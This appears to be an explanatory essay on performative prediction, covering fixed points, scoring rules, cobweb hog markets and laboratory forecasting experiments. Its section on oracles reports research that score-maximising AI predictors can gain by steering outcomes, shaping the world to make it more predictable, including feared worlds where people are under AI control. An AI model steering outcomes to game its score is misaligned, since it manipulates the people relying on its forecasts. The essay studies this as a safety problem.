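# Positive and negative feedback between AI predictions and outcomes, and when predictors gain by steering

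## Forecasts that change their own outcomes

People act on the forecasts they read, and their actions can change the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives two everyday examples. A video platform predicts that a visitor will like a clip and therefore shows it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to click and watch. A traffic service predicts light traffic on a route, so drivers switch to it and the route fills up. The first forecast makes the predicted outcome more likely and the second makes it less likely, effects traditionally called self-fulfilling and self-negating prophecies. Machine learning researchers call any prediction that influences its outcome *performative*.

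Neither positive nor negative feedback is good or bad in itself. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, compare two hospital models. A readmission model estimates which patients will soon be back after discharge. A high estimate can trigger follow-up care that prevents the predicted readmission. A mortality model estimates the chance of death. A high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies as predicted.

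Economists argued about this long before machine learning. In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern held that any economic forecast published with enough authority would change the economy it described and so invalidate itself. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered him in 1954 by showing that a forecaster can often allow for the effect of publication and still be right.

### The response function and its slope

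Their answer needs a little notation. Let p be the published forecast and q what follows from it, either a quantity such as a price or the probability of an event. The *response function* f gives the outcome for every possible forecast:

q = f(p)

The function f covers everything that happens between publication and outcome, including who reads the forecast, how far they believe it, and what they then do. The *slope* b of f is how much the outcome changes when the forecast rises by one unit. Feedback is positive when b is above zero, so that a higher forecast raises the outcome, and negative when b is below zero, so that a higher forecast lowers it. The size of b is the strength of the feedback, and b is zero when people's reactions don't affect the outcome, as with rain. If f is a curve, b varies from point to point.

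*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes hypothetical companies whose investors and customers listen to a profit forecast. A company's actual profit is 70% of what it would have earned with no forecast, plus 60% of the published forecast. For a company that would have earned 6, the response function is f(p) = 4.2 + 0.6p, so b is 0.6. If the forecaster publishes 6, which would have been correct if nobody had been listening, the actual profit is 7.8.

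A published forecast p is accurate if the outcome equals p. Here that means p = 4.2 + 0.6p, hence 0.4p = 4.2 and p = 10.5. Such a forecast is a *fixed point* of f. If 10.5 is published, the company earns exactly that, which is 75% more than it would have earned with no published forecast. A forecast's accuracy therefore doesn't show that it left the outcome unchanged.

The same steps work on any straight line f(p) = a + bp and give the fixed point a/(1 − b). *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) uses such a line for machine learning models, where a is the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model, such as the quality of a video. The formula fails at b = 1, where raising the forecast by one unit also raises the outcome by one unit, so no forecast can match its outcome unless a is zero.

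### When an accurate public forecast exists

Unlike profits, which have no upper limit, probabilities lie between 0 and 1. This guarantees a fixed point if f is continuous, meaning that the outcome never jumps when the forecast changes slightly. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present Simon's argument as a drawing of a square, with the forecast along the bottom, the outcome up the side, and a diagonal where the two are equal. The curve for f runs from the left edge to the right edge without breaking or leaving the square, so it must touch the diagonal. In symbols, f(p) − p is at least 0 when p is 0 and at most 0 when p is 1, so by the intermediate value theorem it equals 0 for some p from 0 to 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the result to forecasts over many outcomes at once.

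A fixed point may not exist if the true chance jumps as the forecast changes. Suppose every driver uses the same app and avoids a road whenever the app puts the chance of a jam at 50% or more. If the true chance is 90% when the forecast is below 50%, and 20% otherwise, no forecast the app can publish will match the true chance. Drivers with many different thresholds would smooth out the jump and restore a fixed point.

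Knowing that such a forecast exists also doesn't tell the forecaster how to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023) objects in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the forecaster has to know f, including how far the public will believe the forecast, and may never learn it.

There may also be more than one fixed point. If p and r are two different fixed points, then f(r) − f(p) = r − p, so the average slope of f between them is exactly 1. The fixed point is therefore unique if b is smaller than 1 in size everywhere, or if f is a falling curve, however steep. A forecaster can choose among several self-confirming forecasts only where positive feedback is strong, as in the bank run that the sociologist Robert Merton described in 1948.

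### Scoring a forecaster who cannot affect the outcome

Whether a forecaster gains by influencing events depends on how forecasts are scored, and the usual scoring method comes from the weather service. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) worried about forecasters who hedged or played the system by announcing something other than what they expected to improve their records. He wanted a scheme that would influence the forecaster "in no undesirable way".

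His remedy was to score forecasts by squared error. The common form of the *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. (Brier's original adds a matching term for the non-event, which doubles the score.) In his example it rained on 3 days out of 10. A forecaster who cannot tell which days will be wet and says 0.3 every day scores 0.49 on each wet day and 0.09 on each dry day, an average of 0.21. Saying 0.2 every day averages 0.22, and saying 0 every day averages 0.30.

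A score under which the honest report does best on average is a *proper scoring rule*. Why the Brier score qualifies becomes clear from its expected value when the true probability is q:

expected score = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is the penalty for being wrong about the probability. The second is the unpredictability of the event, which is 0.25 for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. A forecast does not affect whether it rains, so the second term is fixed, and the forecaster can improve only by bringing p closer to q.

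If we replace q with f(p), the second term also depends on p. A forecaster can then lower the expected score by making the event easier to predict, even if the forecast is somewhat less accurate, so the argument for honesty no longer holds.

### Instability and steering

Feedback can cause two problems that are easy to confuse. The first is that forecasts may not settle as they are repeatedly updated, depending on f and on the *learning rule*, the procedure that turns past outcomes into the next forecast. The second is that a predictor may gain by *steering*, which means choosing a forecast for its effect on the outcome and therefore on the score. Whether it gains depends on f and on the *objective*, the quantity the predictor maximises.

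A loop can be unstable even when the predictor isn't steering. For example, a navigation service might publish each morning the travel time it measured on a road the day before. Drivers react strongly, so when the service publishes a time of p minutes, the trip takes f(p) = 66 − 1.2p minutes, which has its fixed point at 30. If the service starts by publishing 35, drivers stay away and the trip takes 24 minutes. The next day it publishes 24, more drivers take the road, and the trip takes 37.2 minutes. On the third day it publishes 37.2 and the trip takes 21.4. The error changes sign every day and grows by 20%, although the software only copies a number and isn't trying to move traffic. Economists call the same pattern in farm prices a cobweb.

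In general, replacing the forecast with the last outcome (*full retraining*) multiplies the distance from the fixed point by b each round. Hardt proves that when the outcome is a straight-line function of the forecast, this rule converges only if b lies between −1 and 1. But the learning rule matters as much as the slope. With the same road and the same drivers, if the service moves only halfway from its last forecast to the measured time, its forecast goes from 35 to 29.5 and then to 30.05.

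Steering can be just as steady. Suppose visitors to a video platform watch a clip with probability f(p) = 0.4 + 0.5p, where p is the platform's forecast that they will. The fixed point is 0.8, and full retraining approaches it smoothly from any starting forecast. An honest forecast of 0.8 has an expected Brier score of 0.16, where lower is better. A forecast of 1 is wrong, because visitors then watch only 90% of the time, yet its expected score is 0.10. The error adds only 0.01 to the score, and a 90% event is much easier to predict than an 80% one. A predictor that picks the best-scoring forecast therefore publishes 1 every day, and nine visitors in ten watch each day. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) calls a forecast like 0.8 performatively stable and one like 1 performatively optimal, and neither property implies the other.

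Every strictly proper scoring rule, not just the Brier score, can reward an inaccurate forecast. A rule is strictly proper if the honest report is the only best report when the forecast cannot affect the outcome. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove that for every such rule there is a response function, with slope below 1 in size and a single fixed point, at which some inaccurate forecast scores better than the accurate one. Keeping the slope below 1 in size makes full retraining converge, but it does not remove the reward for steering.

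The navigation service and the steering platform differ in whether they take f into account when choosing a forecast. Treutlein and Hudson (2023), in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, describe a predictor that treats the last outcome probability as given, finds the best forecast for it, and repeats. This procedure just iterates f. It may not converge, but if it does, it ends at an accurate forecast, and the scoring rule doesn't affect which one. A predictor that maximises the score of p against f(p) does take f into account, so the scoring rule can affect which forecast it chooses.

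Accuracy can rise even when a predictor has no objective and does not learn. In one experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 people chose between taking one box and taking two in each of five rounds, each time with an AI prediction of what they would do. The system followed a fixed policy. Its accuracy rose over the rounds when it always predicted two boxes, because participants changed their behaviour, but stayed roughly level when it always predicted one. Anyone who saw only the rising accuracy could have concluded that the system was getting better at predicting.

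### Oracles

Many researchers worry about agents, AI systems that pursue goals in the world, and some have suggested building *oracles* instead, systems that only answer questions. The difference between instability and steering matters most for this safety proposal because, as Armstrong and O'Rourke point out, even a perfectly confined oracle can affect the world through its answers.

Proper scoring rules, which may seem the natural objective for an oracle, reward honest probabilities only when the oracle's answer does not influence the outcome. Treutlein, Hudson and Oesterheld (2022), in *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, conclude that oracles that maximise such a score would "essentially act like agents", shaping the world to make it more predictable. They fear that highly predictable worlds include ones in which people are dead or under an AI's control. They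 grant that a single yes-or-no forecast may give an oracle little influence, but worry that this influence may compound over many forecasts, or over forecasts with many possible outcomes.

Preventing predictions from influencing outcomes is an unattractive solution because people consult oracles in order to act on the answers, as Heitzig (2026) points out in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*. He locates the danger in an oracle's freedom to choose among answers that would each come true. For some questions, influencing the outcome is the whole purpose. Someone who asks about future risks wants warnings that help prevent the predicted harm, according to *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), whereas an oracle built to give the answer most likely to come true may phrase it so that it fulfils itself.

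The most developed current proposal tries to let predictions influence outcomes without giving the predictor a motive to steer them. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) distinguish honestly predicting the consequences of actions from making predictions in order to cause those consequences. Their Scientist AI is a predictor whose training never rewards it for the effects of its answers after release. Its predictions are still meant to inform decisions. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an AI agent proposes to install a software patch, the predictor estimates the consequences, and a separate layer permits the installation only if the estimates meet safety thresholds.

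This remedy addresses steering by changing the objective. A slower feedback loop remains, because Bengio and colleagues allow the observed consequences of released predictions to enter the dataset for a later training run. A predictor that learned f from those records could go directly to a fixed point. One that only reproduced past frequencies would, like the navigation service, have no incentive to mislead anyone, but its predictions might not converge.

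## Farmers' price forecasts in the hog market

Farmers sell pigs many months after breeding the sows, so they decide how many sows to breed based on the price they expect. If most farmers expect a high price, they breed more pigs, the supply of pork rises, and the price falls. Economists call this loop the *cobweb model*. The forecast p is the price that farmers expect, and the response function f describes how the market turns their expectations into an actual price q. The loop works even if no agency publishes a forecast.

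### From supply and demand to the slope b

The basic model assumes that the good spoils, so each season's output has to be sold in that season, and that production takes exactly one season. All farmers expect the same price, and each is too small to move the market alone. Supply depends on the expected price p and demand on the actual price q:

supply = s₀ + s₁p

demand = d₀ − d₁q

Here s₁ is the number of extra hogs farmers raise when they expect one more dollar, and d₁ is the number of hogs buyers give up when the price rises by a dollar. The price adjusts until buyers take everything the farmers have brought. Setting supply equal to demand and solving for q gives

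q = (d₀ − s₀)/d₁ − (s₁/d₁)p

This is a straight line a + bp, whose slope b = −s₁/d₁ is minus the ratio of the supply slope to the demand slope. *Slow Learning and Rational Expectations* (Christiano, 2023) uses the same expression. In an ordinary market s₁ and d₁ are both positive, so feedback is negative. It can be very strong if farmers change production a lot in response to the expected price while consumers eat about the same amount of pork whatever it costs, because only a large price cut will then clear a small surplus.

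For example, suppose farmers supply 3p thousand hogs when they expect a price of p dollars, and buyers take 500 − 2q thousand when the actual price is q dollars. Then f(p) = 250 − 1.5p, and b is −1.5. The fixed point is $100. If farmers expect that price, they bring 300 thousand hogs to market, and buyers take exactly that number at $100.

### Naive expectations

The first cobweb models assumed that farmers expect whatever price they got last time, which economists call *naive expectations*. This is equivalent to full retraining. If farmers start by expecting $110, they bring 330 thousand hogs to market, which sell for $85. Next season they expect $85 and bring 255 thousand, and the price rises to $122.50. The season after that, it falls to $66.25. On a supply and demand diagram, the path winds around the point where the two lines cross and looks like a cobweb, which gives the models their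 name.

Each error is b times the last, as with the navigation service's travel times, so prices converge only if b is between −1 and 1. In this market, that means supply responds less to price than demand does. If b is exactly −1, prices alternate forever between the same two values.

Cobweb theory began as a correction to the American economist Henry Moore, who estimated supply and demand for potatoes in 1925 and assumed that the market would return to balance after a disturbance. According to *Cobweb Theory, Market Stability, and Price Expectations* (Poitras, 2023), Umberto Ricci, Jan Tinbergen and Henry Schultz each published cobweb models in 1930, apparently independently. Ricci pointed out that Moore's estimates implied growing swings, and concluded that the American economy, as far as potatoes went, was "at the mercy of the tragic fate of a growing disequilibrium". In a later restatement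 of Moore's figures, the supply slope is 0.801 and the demand slope is 0.702, so b is about −1.14.

*The Cobweb Theorem* (Ezekiel, 1938) classifies fluctuations as continuous, divergent or convergent. It limits the theory to goods whose output depends on price alone, takes at least a full period to change, and then determines the price. Many crops don't meet these conditions, because weather affects the harvest and farmers can plough a crop under. Ezekiel, writing during the Depression, still concluded that even a perfectly competitive market need not correct itself.

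### Adaptive expectations

Nerlove (1958), in *Adaptive Expectations and Cobweb Phenomena*, replaced the naive rule with a more cautious one. Under *adaptive expectations* farmers move their forecast only a fraction λ of the way from the old forecast to the latest price:

new forecast = p + λ(f(p) − p)

If the forecast is e above the fixed point, the price is be above it, so the gap f(p) − p equals (b − 1)e. The new distance is therefore

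e + λ(b − 1)e = [1 − λ(1 − b)]e

The expression in square brackets is the multiplier. Convergence requires it to lie between −1 and 1, which gives two conditions:

- b must be below 1.
- λ(1 − b) must be below 2.

When λ = 1, these reduce to the naive condition that b lies between −1 and 1. The table shows the first three distances from the fixed point, starting from 1.

| Slope b | Naive, λ = 1 | Adaptive, λ = 0.5 |
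|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1, −4, 16 | 1, −1.5, 2.25 |
| −1.5 | 1, −1.5, 2.25 | 1, −0.25, 0.06 |
| −0.5 | 1, −0.5, 0.25 | 1, 0.25, 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 1, 0.75, 0.56 |
| 1.2 | 1, 1.2, 1.44 | 1, 1.1, 1.21 |

For the hog farmers, with b = −1.5, any λ below 0.8 works. If b is −4, λ must be below 0.4, so half steps are too large. A small enough step works however strong the negative feedback is.

When positive feedback is strong, smaller steps slow the forecast's divergence but don't stop it. With b = 1.2, the multiplier is 1 + 0.2λ, which is above 1 for every λ between 0 and 1.

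Suppose the forecast is above the fixed point. Under negative feedback, the price comes out below the fixed point, so moving the forecast toward the observed price moves it in the right direction, and the only danger is overshooting. When b is above 1, the price comes out even further above the fixed point than the forecast was, so any step toward the observed price moves the forecast away from the fixed point, however small the step.

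Slower updating also delays convergence when positive feedback is weak. With b = 0.5, naive forecasts halve the error each round without overshooting, while half steps remove only a quarter of it.

Under Nerlove's rule, more markets are stable, but not all. Poitras reports that Nerlove applied it to American cotton, wheat and corn from 1909 to 1932 and found cotton and corn stable but wheat apparently unstable. Nerlove found the wheat result hard to believe and suggested that the instability might hold only within a certain range of prices.

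### Learning with shrinking steps

Farmers who average all the prices they have seen take smaller and smaller steps, because each new price counts for less in a longer record. If they give their initial guess the weight of one observation, λ is 1/2 after the first season, then 1/3, then 1/4, and so on. With b = −4, their forecast's distance from the fixed point goes 1, −1.5, 1, −0.25, 0. The error grows at first, while the steps are too large, and then shrinks to zero.

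Since λ eventually becomes small enough to meet the second stability condition for any negative slope, the only remaining condition is that b is below 1. The steps do not shrink so fast that the forecast stops short, because the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... grows without limit.

Bray and Savin (1986), in *Rational Expectations Equilibria, Learning, and Model Specification*, made this idea more realistic. Their farmers predict the price by regressing past prices on something they can observe, such as the cost of feed. The farmers treat this relationship as constant, although their own changing forecasts keep altering it. Their model is therefore technically wrong, but they can still reach the right forecast. As Evans and McGough (2020) state the theorem in *Adaptive Learning in Macroeconomics*, the estimates converge with probability 1 if b is below 1 and with probability 0 if b is above 1. Bray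 and Savin proved the result for b below 1, and Albert Marcet and Thomas Sargent later proved it for b above 1.

There is a shortcut to the same condition, which George Evans and Seppo Honkapohja developed into a general test called *expectational stability*. Imagine that the forecast moves continuously toward the outcome it produces, at a speed equal to the gap between them:

dp/dτ = f(p) − p

where τ is an imaginary time that runs alongside the learning. Near a fixed point the distance e then changes at the rate (b − 1)e, so it shrinks exactly when b is below 1. If f is a curve with several fixed points, the test uses the slope at each one, and learners can reach some of them but not others.

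Convergence in this sense may take impractically long. With shrinking steps, the expected error falls roughly in proportion to t^(b − 1), where t is the number of rounds. Christiano calculates that learners close two thirds of the initial gap in 2 rounds when b is 0, about 10 when b is 0.5, over 100 when b is 0.75, and billions when b is 0.95. Fixed steps are much faster. With λ = 0.5 and b = 0.95, the same formula as before gives about 43 rounds, and naive forecasts need only about 21. People may not converge at all. In *Adaptive Behavior in the Lab*, Hennequin, Hommes and colleagues (2025) found that laboratory markets with feedback of about this strength were unstable, although standard learning theory predicts that they converge.

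Slopes close to 1 don't occur in the pork market, but Christiano argues that they do occur in whole economies. A central bank's policy rule can change the slope, b. If people expect lower inflation, the bank can normally cut interest rates, which keeps the expectation from reinforcing itself. Once the rate is at zero, it can't fall further. Lower expected inflation then makes borrowing more expensive in real terms, which pushes actual inflation down, and b is high. In Christiano's simulations of this situation, people learn so slowly that the eventual outcome is a poor guide to what happens in the meantime.

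Shrinking steps have another drawback in a market that keeps changing, because old prices become misleading and their influence on a long average fades slowly. A fixed λ tracks changes better, but the forecast keeps reacting to every chance movement of the price, so it hovers around the fixed point without settling. Evans and McGough report that applied models of quarterly data usually set λ between 0.01 and 0.05.

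### Muth's objection

All of these farmers update their forecasts mechanically. Muth (1961), in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, objected that dynamic models "do not assume enough rationality" and that people with money at stake would not behave this way for long. In the naive example, farmers who expect an above-average price always get a below-average one, and vice versa. Anyone who noticed could profit by raising hogs when others cut back, or by selling forecasts to the other farmers. These opportunities disappear only when the farmers' average expectation equals the prediction of the relevant economic theory. Muth called such expectations *rational*.

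In the hog example, farmers therefore solve p = 250 − 1.5p and expect $100. Disease or bad weather still moves the price from season to season, but the forecasts no longer do. Without an updating rule there are no stability conditions, and the only requirement is that b is not exactly 1. Muth also concluded that if firms already expect what the theory predicts, publishing that prediction will have no substantial effect on the economy unless it contains inside information.

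The profit argument is strong under negative feedback because only some farmers need to forecast well. Those who foresee a glut cut their own production, which removes much of the glut. Suppose a share s of farmers correctly foresees the actual price, allowing for what the others will do, while the rest stay naive. The multiplier then changes from b to b(1 − s)/(1 − bs). With b = −1.5, prices converge if s exceeds one sixth. For any negative b, a share of one half is enough.

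Muth's argument also partly supports Nerlove's. Muth shows that if a supply shock is permanent, such as a lasting change in technology, the rational forecast is itself adaptive, with a step that depends on supply and demand. In the notation used here, the step is λ = 1/(1 − b), or 0.4 for the hog farmers, and it makes the multiplier in the stability condition zero. A forecaster who moves only part of the way to the last price may therefore be making full use of the evidence, if the step is the right size.

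### Replies to Muth

One reply is that $100 is only the right forecast if other farmers also expect $100. Evans and McGough make the general point that it is not usually rational to have rational expectations unless everyone else has them. If last season's price was $85 and all the other farmers expect $85 again, the price will be $122.50, and a farmer who expects $100 will be $22.50 too low. Farmers profit from predicting the actual price, which can be far from the fixed point while others are still learning.

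In 1992 the French economist Roger Guesnerie proposed a test of whether farmers could reach the correct forecast together by reasoning alone, assuming everyone knows the model and knows that everyone else is rational. Suppose all farmers are sure that the price will lie between $90 and $110. If b is −0.5, they can work out that the resulting price must lie between $95 and $105. Everyone knows that the others can work this out too, so the range narrows again, to between $97.50 and $102.50, and eventually only $100 is left. If b is −1.5, the first step widens the range to between $85 and $115, so reasoning doesn't help them settle on a price. Reasoning alone therefore works only when b is between −1 and 1, the same condition as for naive updating. Farmers facing stronger negative feedback need experience, and the theorem on regression learning suggests that experience is enough.

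### Evidence from real hog cycles

*The Hog Cycle and the Cobweb Theorem* (Harlow, 1960) described a surprisingly regular four-year cycle in American hogs over the previous decade. This fits poorly with Muth's theory, because regular cycles should be hard to find if farmers had learned the fixed point. It also fits poorly with the naive cobweb model. High and low prices alternate in that model, so a full cycle takes two production periods, and economists usually predicted a two-year cycle for hogs. Ronald Coase and Ronald Fowler had raised a similar objection about British pigs in 1935. Muth noted that the cattle cycle Ezekiel had offered as evidence would require a production period of five to seven years.

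Muth also warned against reading too much into price cycles. Even purely random prices peak every three periods on average, since each of three neighbouring values is equally likely to be the highest, and shocks that last several periods can lengthen the interval. He thought direct evidence on expectations was more favourable to his theory. Farmers' average expectations were considerably more accurate than simple extrapolation in the one period that Earl Heady and Donald Kaldor had studied. Surveys in several industries found that firms underestimated changes but usually predicted their direction correctly, whereas naive cobweb farmers would get the direction wrong.

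*The Hog Cycle as Harmonic Motion* offers a different explanation of the cycle's length. In its model, farmers respond to a good price by changing how fast production grows, so the level of production changes only gradually. Each cycle of a steady oscillation then lasts four times the delay between decision and sale, so a one-year delay produces the observed four-year cycle. If this is right, the cobweb model correctly treats the feedback as negative but gets its timing wrong, and its stability conditions do not apply to hogs without changes.

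Researchers also disagree about whether the cycle will last. Hayes and Schmitz (1985), in *Hog Cycles and Countercyclical Production Response*, argued that producers who can foresee a cycle should produce against it, so that it fades as information gets cheaper and herds get larger. But Parker and Shonkwiler (2014), in *On the centenary of the German hog cycle*, found a significant four-year cycle in German data from the late twentieth and early twenty-first centuries, and evidence that it was becoming more volatile. They modelled the cycle as partly random, which could still fit Muth's rational expectations hypothesis, because farmers can't exploit a cycle whose turns they can't foresee. Berg and Huffaker (2015), in *Economic Dynamics of the German Hog-Price Cycle*, instead reconstructed a deterministic, nonlinear cycle from German hog prices, which is harder to reconcile with farmers using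 all the available information.

Producers probably differ in how they forecast prices. Hommes (2011), in *The heterogeneous expectations hypothesis*, cites estimates by Jean-Paul Chavas that about 47% of producers in the American beef market are naive, 18% are rational, and 35% extrapolate from past prices with a simple statistical model. Muth had allowed for such differences but thought they would matter little as long as individual errors were not strongly correlated, because forecasts that are too high would offset forecasts that are too low.

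Hommes (2013), in *Market Psychology, Animal Spirits and Reflexivity*, argues that the theory's weak point is the condition that people's errors be uncorrelated, since they often are correlated, especially under positive feedback. A forecast that everyone reads and believes is the extreme case. All the farmers who rely on it make the same mistake in the same season, so their errors don't cancel.

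## Laboratory markets that differ only in the sign or strength of feedback

Hog price records are weak evidence about the effect of the sign of feedback, because the pork market differs from others, such as the stock market, in many other ways. Economists have therefore built small artificial markets in which people only forecast a price. In a *learning-to-forecast experiment*, a computer converts the participants' forecasts into production or purchases, calculates the resulting price and displays it before they forecast again. The experimenters choose the response function, so they can change the slope b without moving the fixed point.

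### Two markets with opposite slopes

Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2009), in *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback*, compared the two signs directly. They divided 78 people, mostly students in Amsterdam, into 13 markets of six forecasters each, and ran every market for 50 periods. Six markets had negative feedback and seven had positive feedback. If p is the average of the six forecasts and q is the price, the two rules were

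negative feedback: q = 60 − (20/21)(p − 60) + noise

positive feedback: q = 60 + (20/21)(p − 60) + noise

The noise had a standard deviation of 0.5. Both markets had their fixed point at 60, and b was −20/21 in one and +20/21 in the other, or about 0.95 in absolute value.

Both equations come from standard economic models set out in an earlier paper on the same experiment, *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems* (Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues, 2004). The negative market is a cobweb market with a supply slope of 1 and a demand slope of 1.05, so b is −1/1.05. In the positive market, traders buy an asset to resell later, and they demand more when they expect a higher price. They discount that price at an interest rate of 5%, so b is 1/1.05.

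The researchers paid participants only for accuracy. Each forecast earned 1300 points minus 1300/49 times the squared error. An error of 1 lowered the score by about 2% of the maximum, and an error of 7 or more earned nothing. Participants had nothing to gain from steering, because the noise in the price was equally large whatever they forecast.

Participants saw past prices and their own past forecasts, but not each other's. The researchers described the market in words, including whether higher forecasts raised supply or demand, but withheld the equations so that nobody could calculate the equilibrium price of 60.

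### What prices did

In the negative-feedback markets, prices fluctuated for a few periods and then settled close to 60, usually well before the tenth period. Occasionally a participant entered an extreme forecast, but this moved the price only briefly.

Prices under positive feedback moved slowly and smoothly, mostly swinging above and below 60. The swings shrank in most of the seven markets, but in two it was unclear whether the price would ever settle. A single participant's mistake could set off a new, larger swing.

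Forecasters agreed with one another sooner under positive feedback than under negative feedback, although the positive-feedback markets took longer to reach the fixed-point price of 60. Heemeijer and colleagues recorded the first period in which at least four of the six participants in every group came within 5% of the actual price. This happened in period 4 under positive feedback and period 8 under negative feedback. In one positive-feedback market that Hommes describes, participants agreed within two or three periods on a price of around 30, half the fixed-point price.

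Participants in the positive feedback markets could agree on a wrong price because doing so barely reduced their earnings. Suppose all six forecast 81. Under positive feedback the price is 80, so each is off by 1 and earns 98% of the maximum. Under negative feedback the price is 40, so each is off by 41 and earns nothing. Hommes (2013), in *Reflexivity, expectations feedback and almost self-fulfilling equilibria*, points out that when b is close to 1, every price is almost self-fulfilling. Participants in both kinds of market earned close to the maximum, so a forecaster's accuracy is weak evidence of how far the price is from its fixed point.

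Muth expected individual errors to offset one another. Hommes argues that this happened only under negative feedback, where early forecasts were scattered around 60 and the price reached 60 before the forecasters agreed on it.

### Why the difference is surprising

The researchers chose the slopes so that both markets would be stable under naive forecasts, in which everyone repeats the last price. With such forecasts, the two markets would have converged equally fast, because their slopes, 20/21 and −20/21, have the same size. In either market, a price starting 20 away from 60 would have taken 39 periods to come within 3 of it. The price would have approached 60 from one side under positive feedback and alternated between the two sides under negative feedback.

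People in the negative-feedback markets did far better than this. People in the positive-feedback markets overshot 60, which naive forecasters never do when b is positive, except because of noise. The equations alone therefore don't explain the results, and participants must have used different forecasting rules in the two markets.

In the groups that Heemeijer and colleagues treat as typical, the forecasting rules in the two markets started to diverge in the third period. Many participants in both markets had used the first price as their forecast for the second period. Under negative feedback, the price then jumped to the other side of 60 and most of them earned nothing, which gave them a strong reason to change their rule. Under positive feedback, the price stayed on the same side, and some participants already earned nearly the maximum.

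Adaptive expectations can explain the fast convergence under negative feedback. If participants move their forecasts halfway to the last price (λ = 1/2), the error is multiplied each period by 1 − λ(1 − b). This multiplier is about 0.02 when b is −20/21, so the error almost vanishes in one period. When b is +20/21, the multiplier is about 0.98, so the price converges more slowly than with naive forecasts but still approaches equilibrium from one side. Prices swing only if forecasters extrapolate.

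### The effect of trend-following

Suppose everyone forecasts the last price plus g times the last change in price. With g = 0 they are naive, and with g = 1 they expect the last change to repeat itself in full. Let x(t) be the price's distance from 60 in period t, and leave out the noise. The forecast's distance from 60 is then x(t−1) + g[x(t−1) − x(t−2)], and the market multiplies it by b:

x(t) = b(1 + g)x(t−1) − bg x(t−2)

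To find out whether the distance grows or shrinks, look for paths on which it changes by a constant factor z each period. Replacing x(t) with z² times x(t−2), and x(t−1) with z times x(t−2), gives

z² − b(1 + g)z + bg = 0

This equation has two roots, and prices converge from every starting point only if both are smaller than 1 in size.

A realistic value for g is 0.67, the average coefficient that Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025) report in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* for people in the positive-feedback markets. The average in the negative-feedback markets was zero. With g = 0.67 and b = +20/21, the roots are a pair of complex numbers of size √(bg), about 0.80, so distances shrink by roughly 20% per period. With the same g and b = −20/21, the roots are 0.33 and −1.92, so the error changes sign each period and nearly doubles.

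Even weak trend-following destabilises a negative-feedback market. When b is negative and g is zero or positive, prices converge only if b(1 + 2g) is above −1. At b = −20/21, g must therefore be below 0.025. Prices also converge at this b if forecasters expect the trend to reverse with g = −0.5, because both roots then have size 0.69.

When b is between 0 and 1, trend-followers cause instability only if bg exceeds 1. At b = +20/21, they can extrapolate up to 105% of the last change before the swings start to grow.

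An example shows why forecasters who care about accuracy would learn different habits in the two markets. Suppose the last two prices were 62 and 66, and all participants extrapolate with g = 0.67, so they forecast 68.68. Under positive feedback the price is 68.27. They are off by 0.41, while someone who had repeated the last price would have been off by more than 2. Under negative feedback the price is 51.73, so the trend-followers are off by almost 17 and earn nothing.

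The average coefficient of 0.67 doesn't explain the persistent swings. If everyone used it, prices would converge faster than with naive forecasts. With g = 1, the swings look more like the observed ones and last about 29 periods each, but each is half as large as the one before. Continuing swings therefore require either some forecasters who extrapolate more strongly than average, at least some of the time, or repeated disturbances such as participants' mistakes.

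Mikhail Anufriev and Cars Hommes built this variation into a *heuristics switching model*. Simulated forecasters choose among four rules: an adaptive rule that moves 65% of the way to the last price, a weak trend rule with g = 0.4, a strong trend rule with g = 1.3, and a rule that adds the last change to a mixture of the last price and the long-run average. They gradually switch to the rules with the smallest recent errors. Hommes reports that in the negative-feedback market, more than 90% of the simulated forecasters use the adaptive rule within 20 periods, whereas the trend rules dominate under positive feedback. The strong trend rule is unstable at b = 20/21, since bg is 1.24, but forecasters keep switching to it as long as the price keeps moving in one direction.

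The model's simulated prices closely match the experimental ones. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the model uses the actual past prices to predict each new one, and its designers based the rules on what earlier participants did.

The markets also differed slightly in their instructions. Participants in the negative-feedback markets read that they were advising importers, while those in the positive-feedback markets read that they were advising traders who planned to resell, which could encourage them to think about trends. But trend-following also worked badly under negative feedback and well under positive feedback, as the calculation predicts, so the wording is unlikely to be the main reason the markets behaved differently.

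### Changing the strength of positive feedback

If positive feedback causes trouble by allowing trend-following, weaker positive feedback should cause less. The largest stable value of g is 1/b, which rises as b falls. Joep Sonnemans and Jan Tuinstra tested this in 2010 with slopes of 0.67 and 0.95. The price mostly converged to the fixed point when the slope was 0.67 but stayed away from it when the slope was 0.95.

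Bao and Hommes (2015), in *When Speculators Meet Constructors*, filled in part of the gap with an artificial housing market. Investors who expect higher house prices buy more, which pushes the price up. Builders who expect higher prices build more, which pushes it down. If both groups have the same expectations, the slope is

b = (1 − c)/1.05

where c measures how strongly builders respond. The researchers set c at 0, 0.1 and 0.25 and adjusted the rental income so that the fixed point was always 60. They counted a market as converged once the price came within 3 of 60 and stayed there.

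| Slope b | Largest stable g | Markets | Converged | Average distance from 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.05 | 4 | 0 | 87% |
| 0.86 | 1.17 | 5 | 0 | 21% |
| 0.71 | 1.40 | 6 | 6 | 5% |

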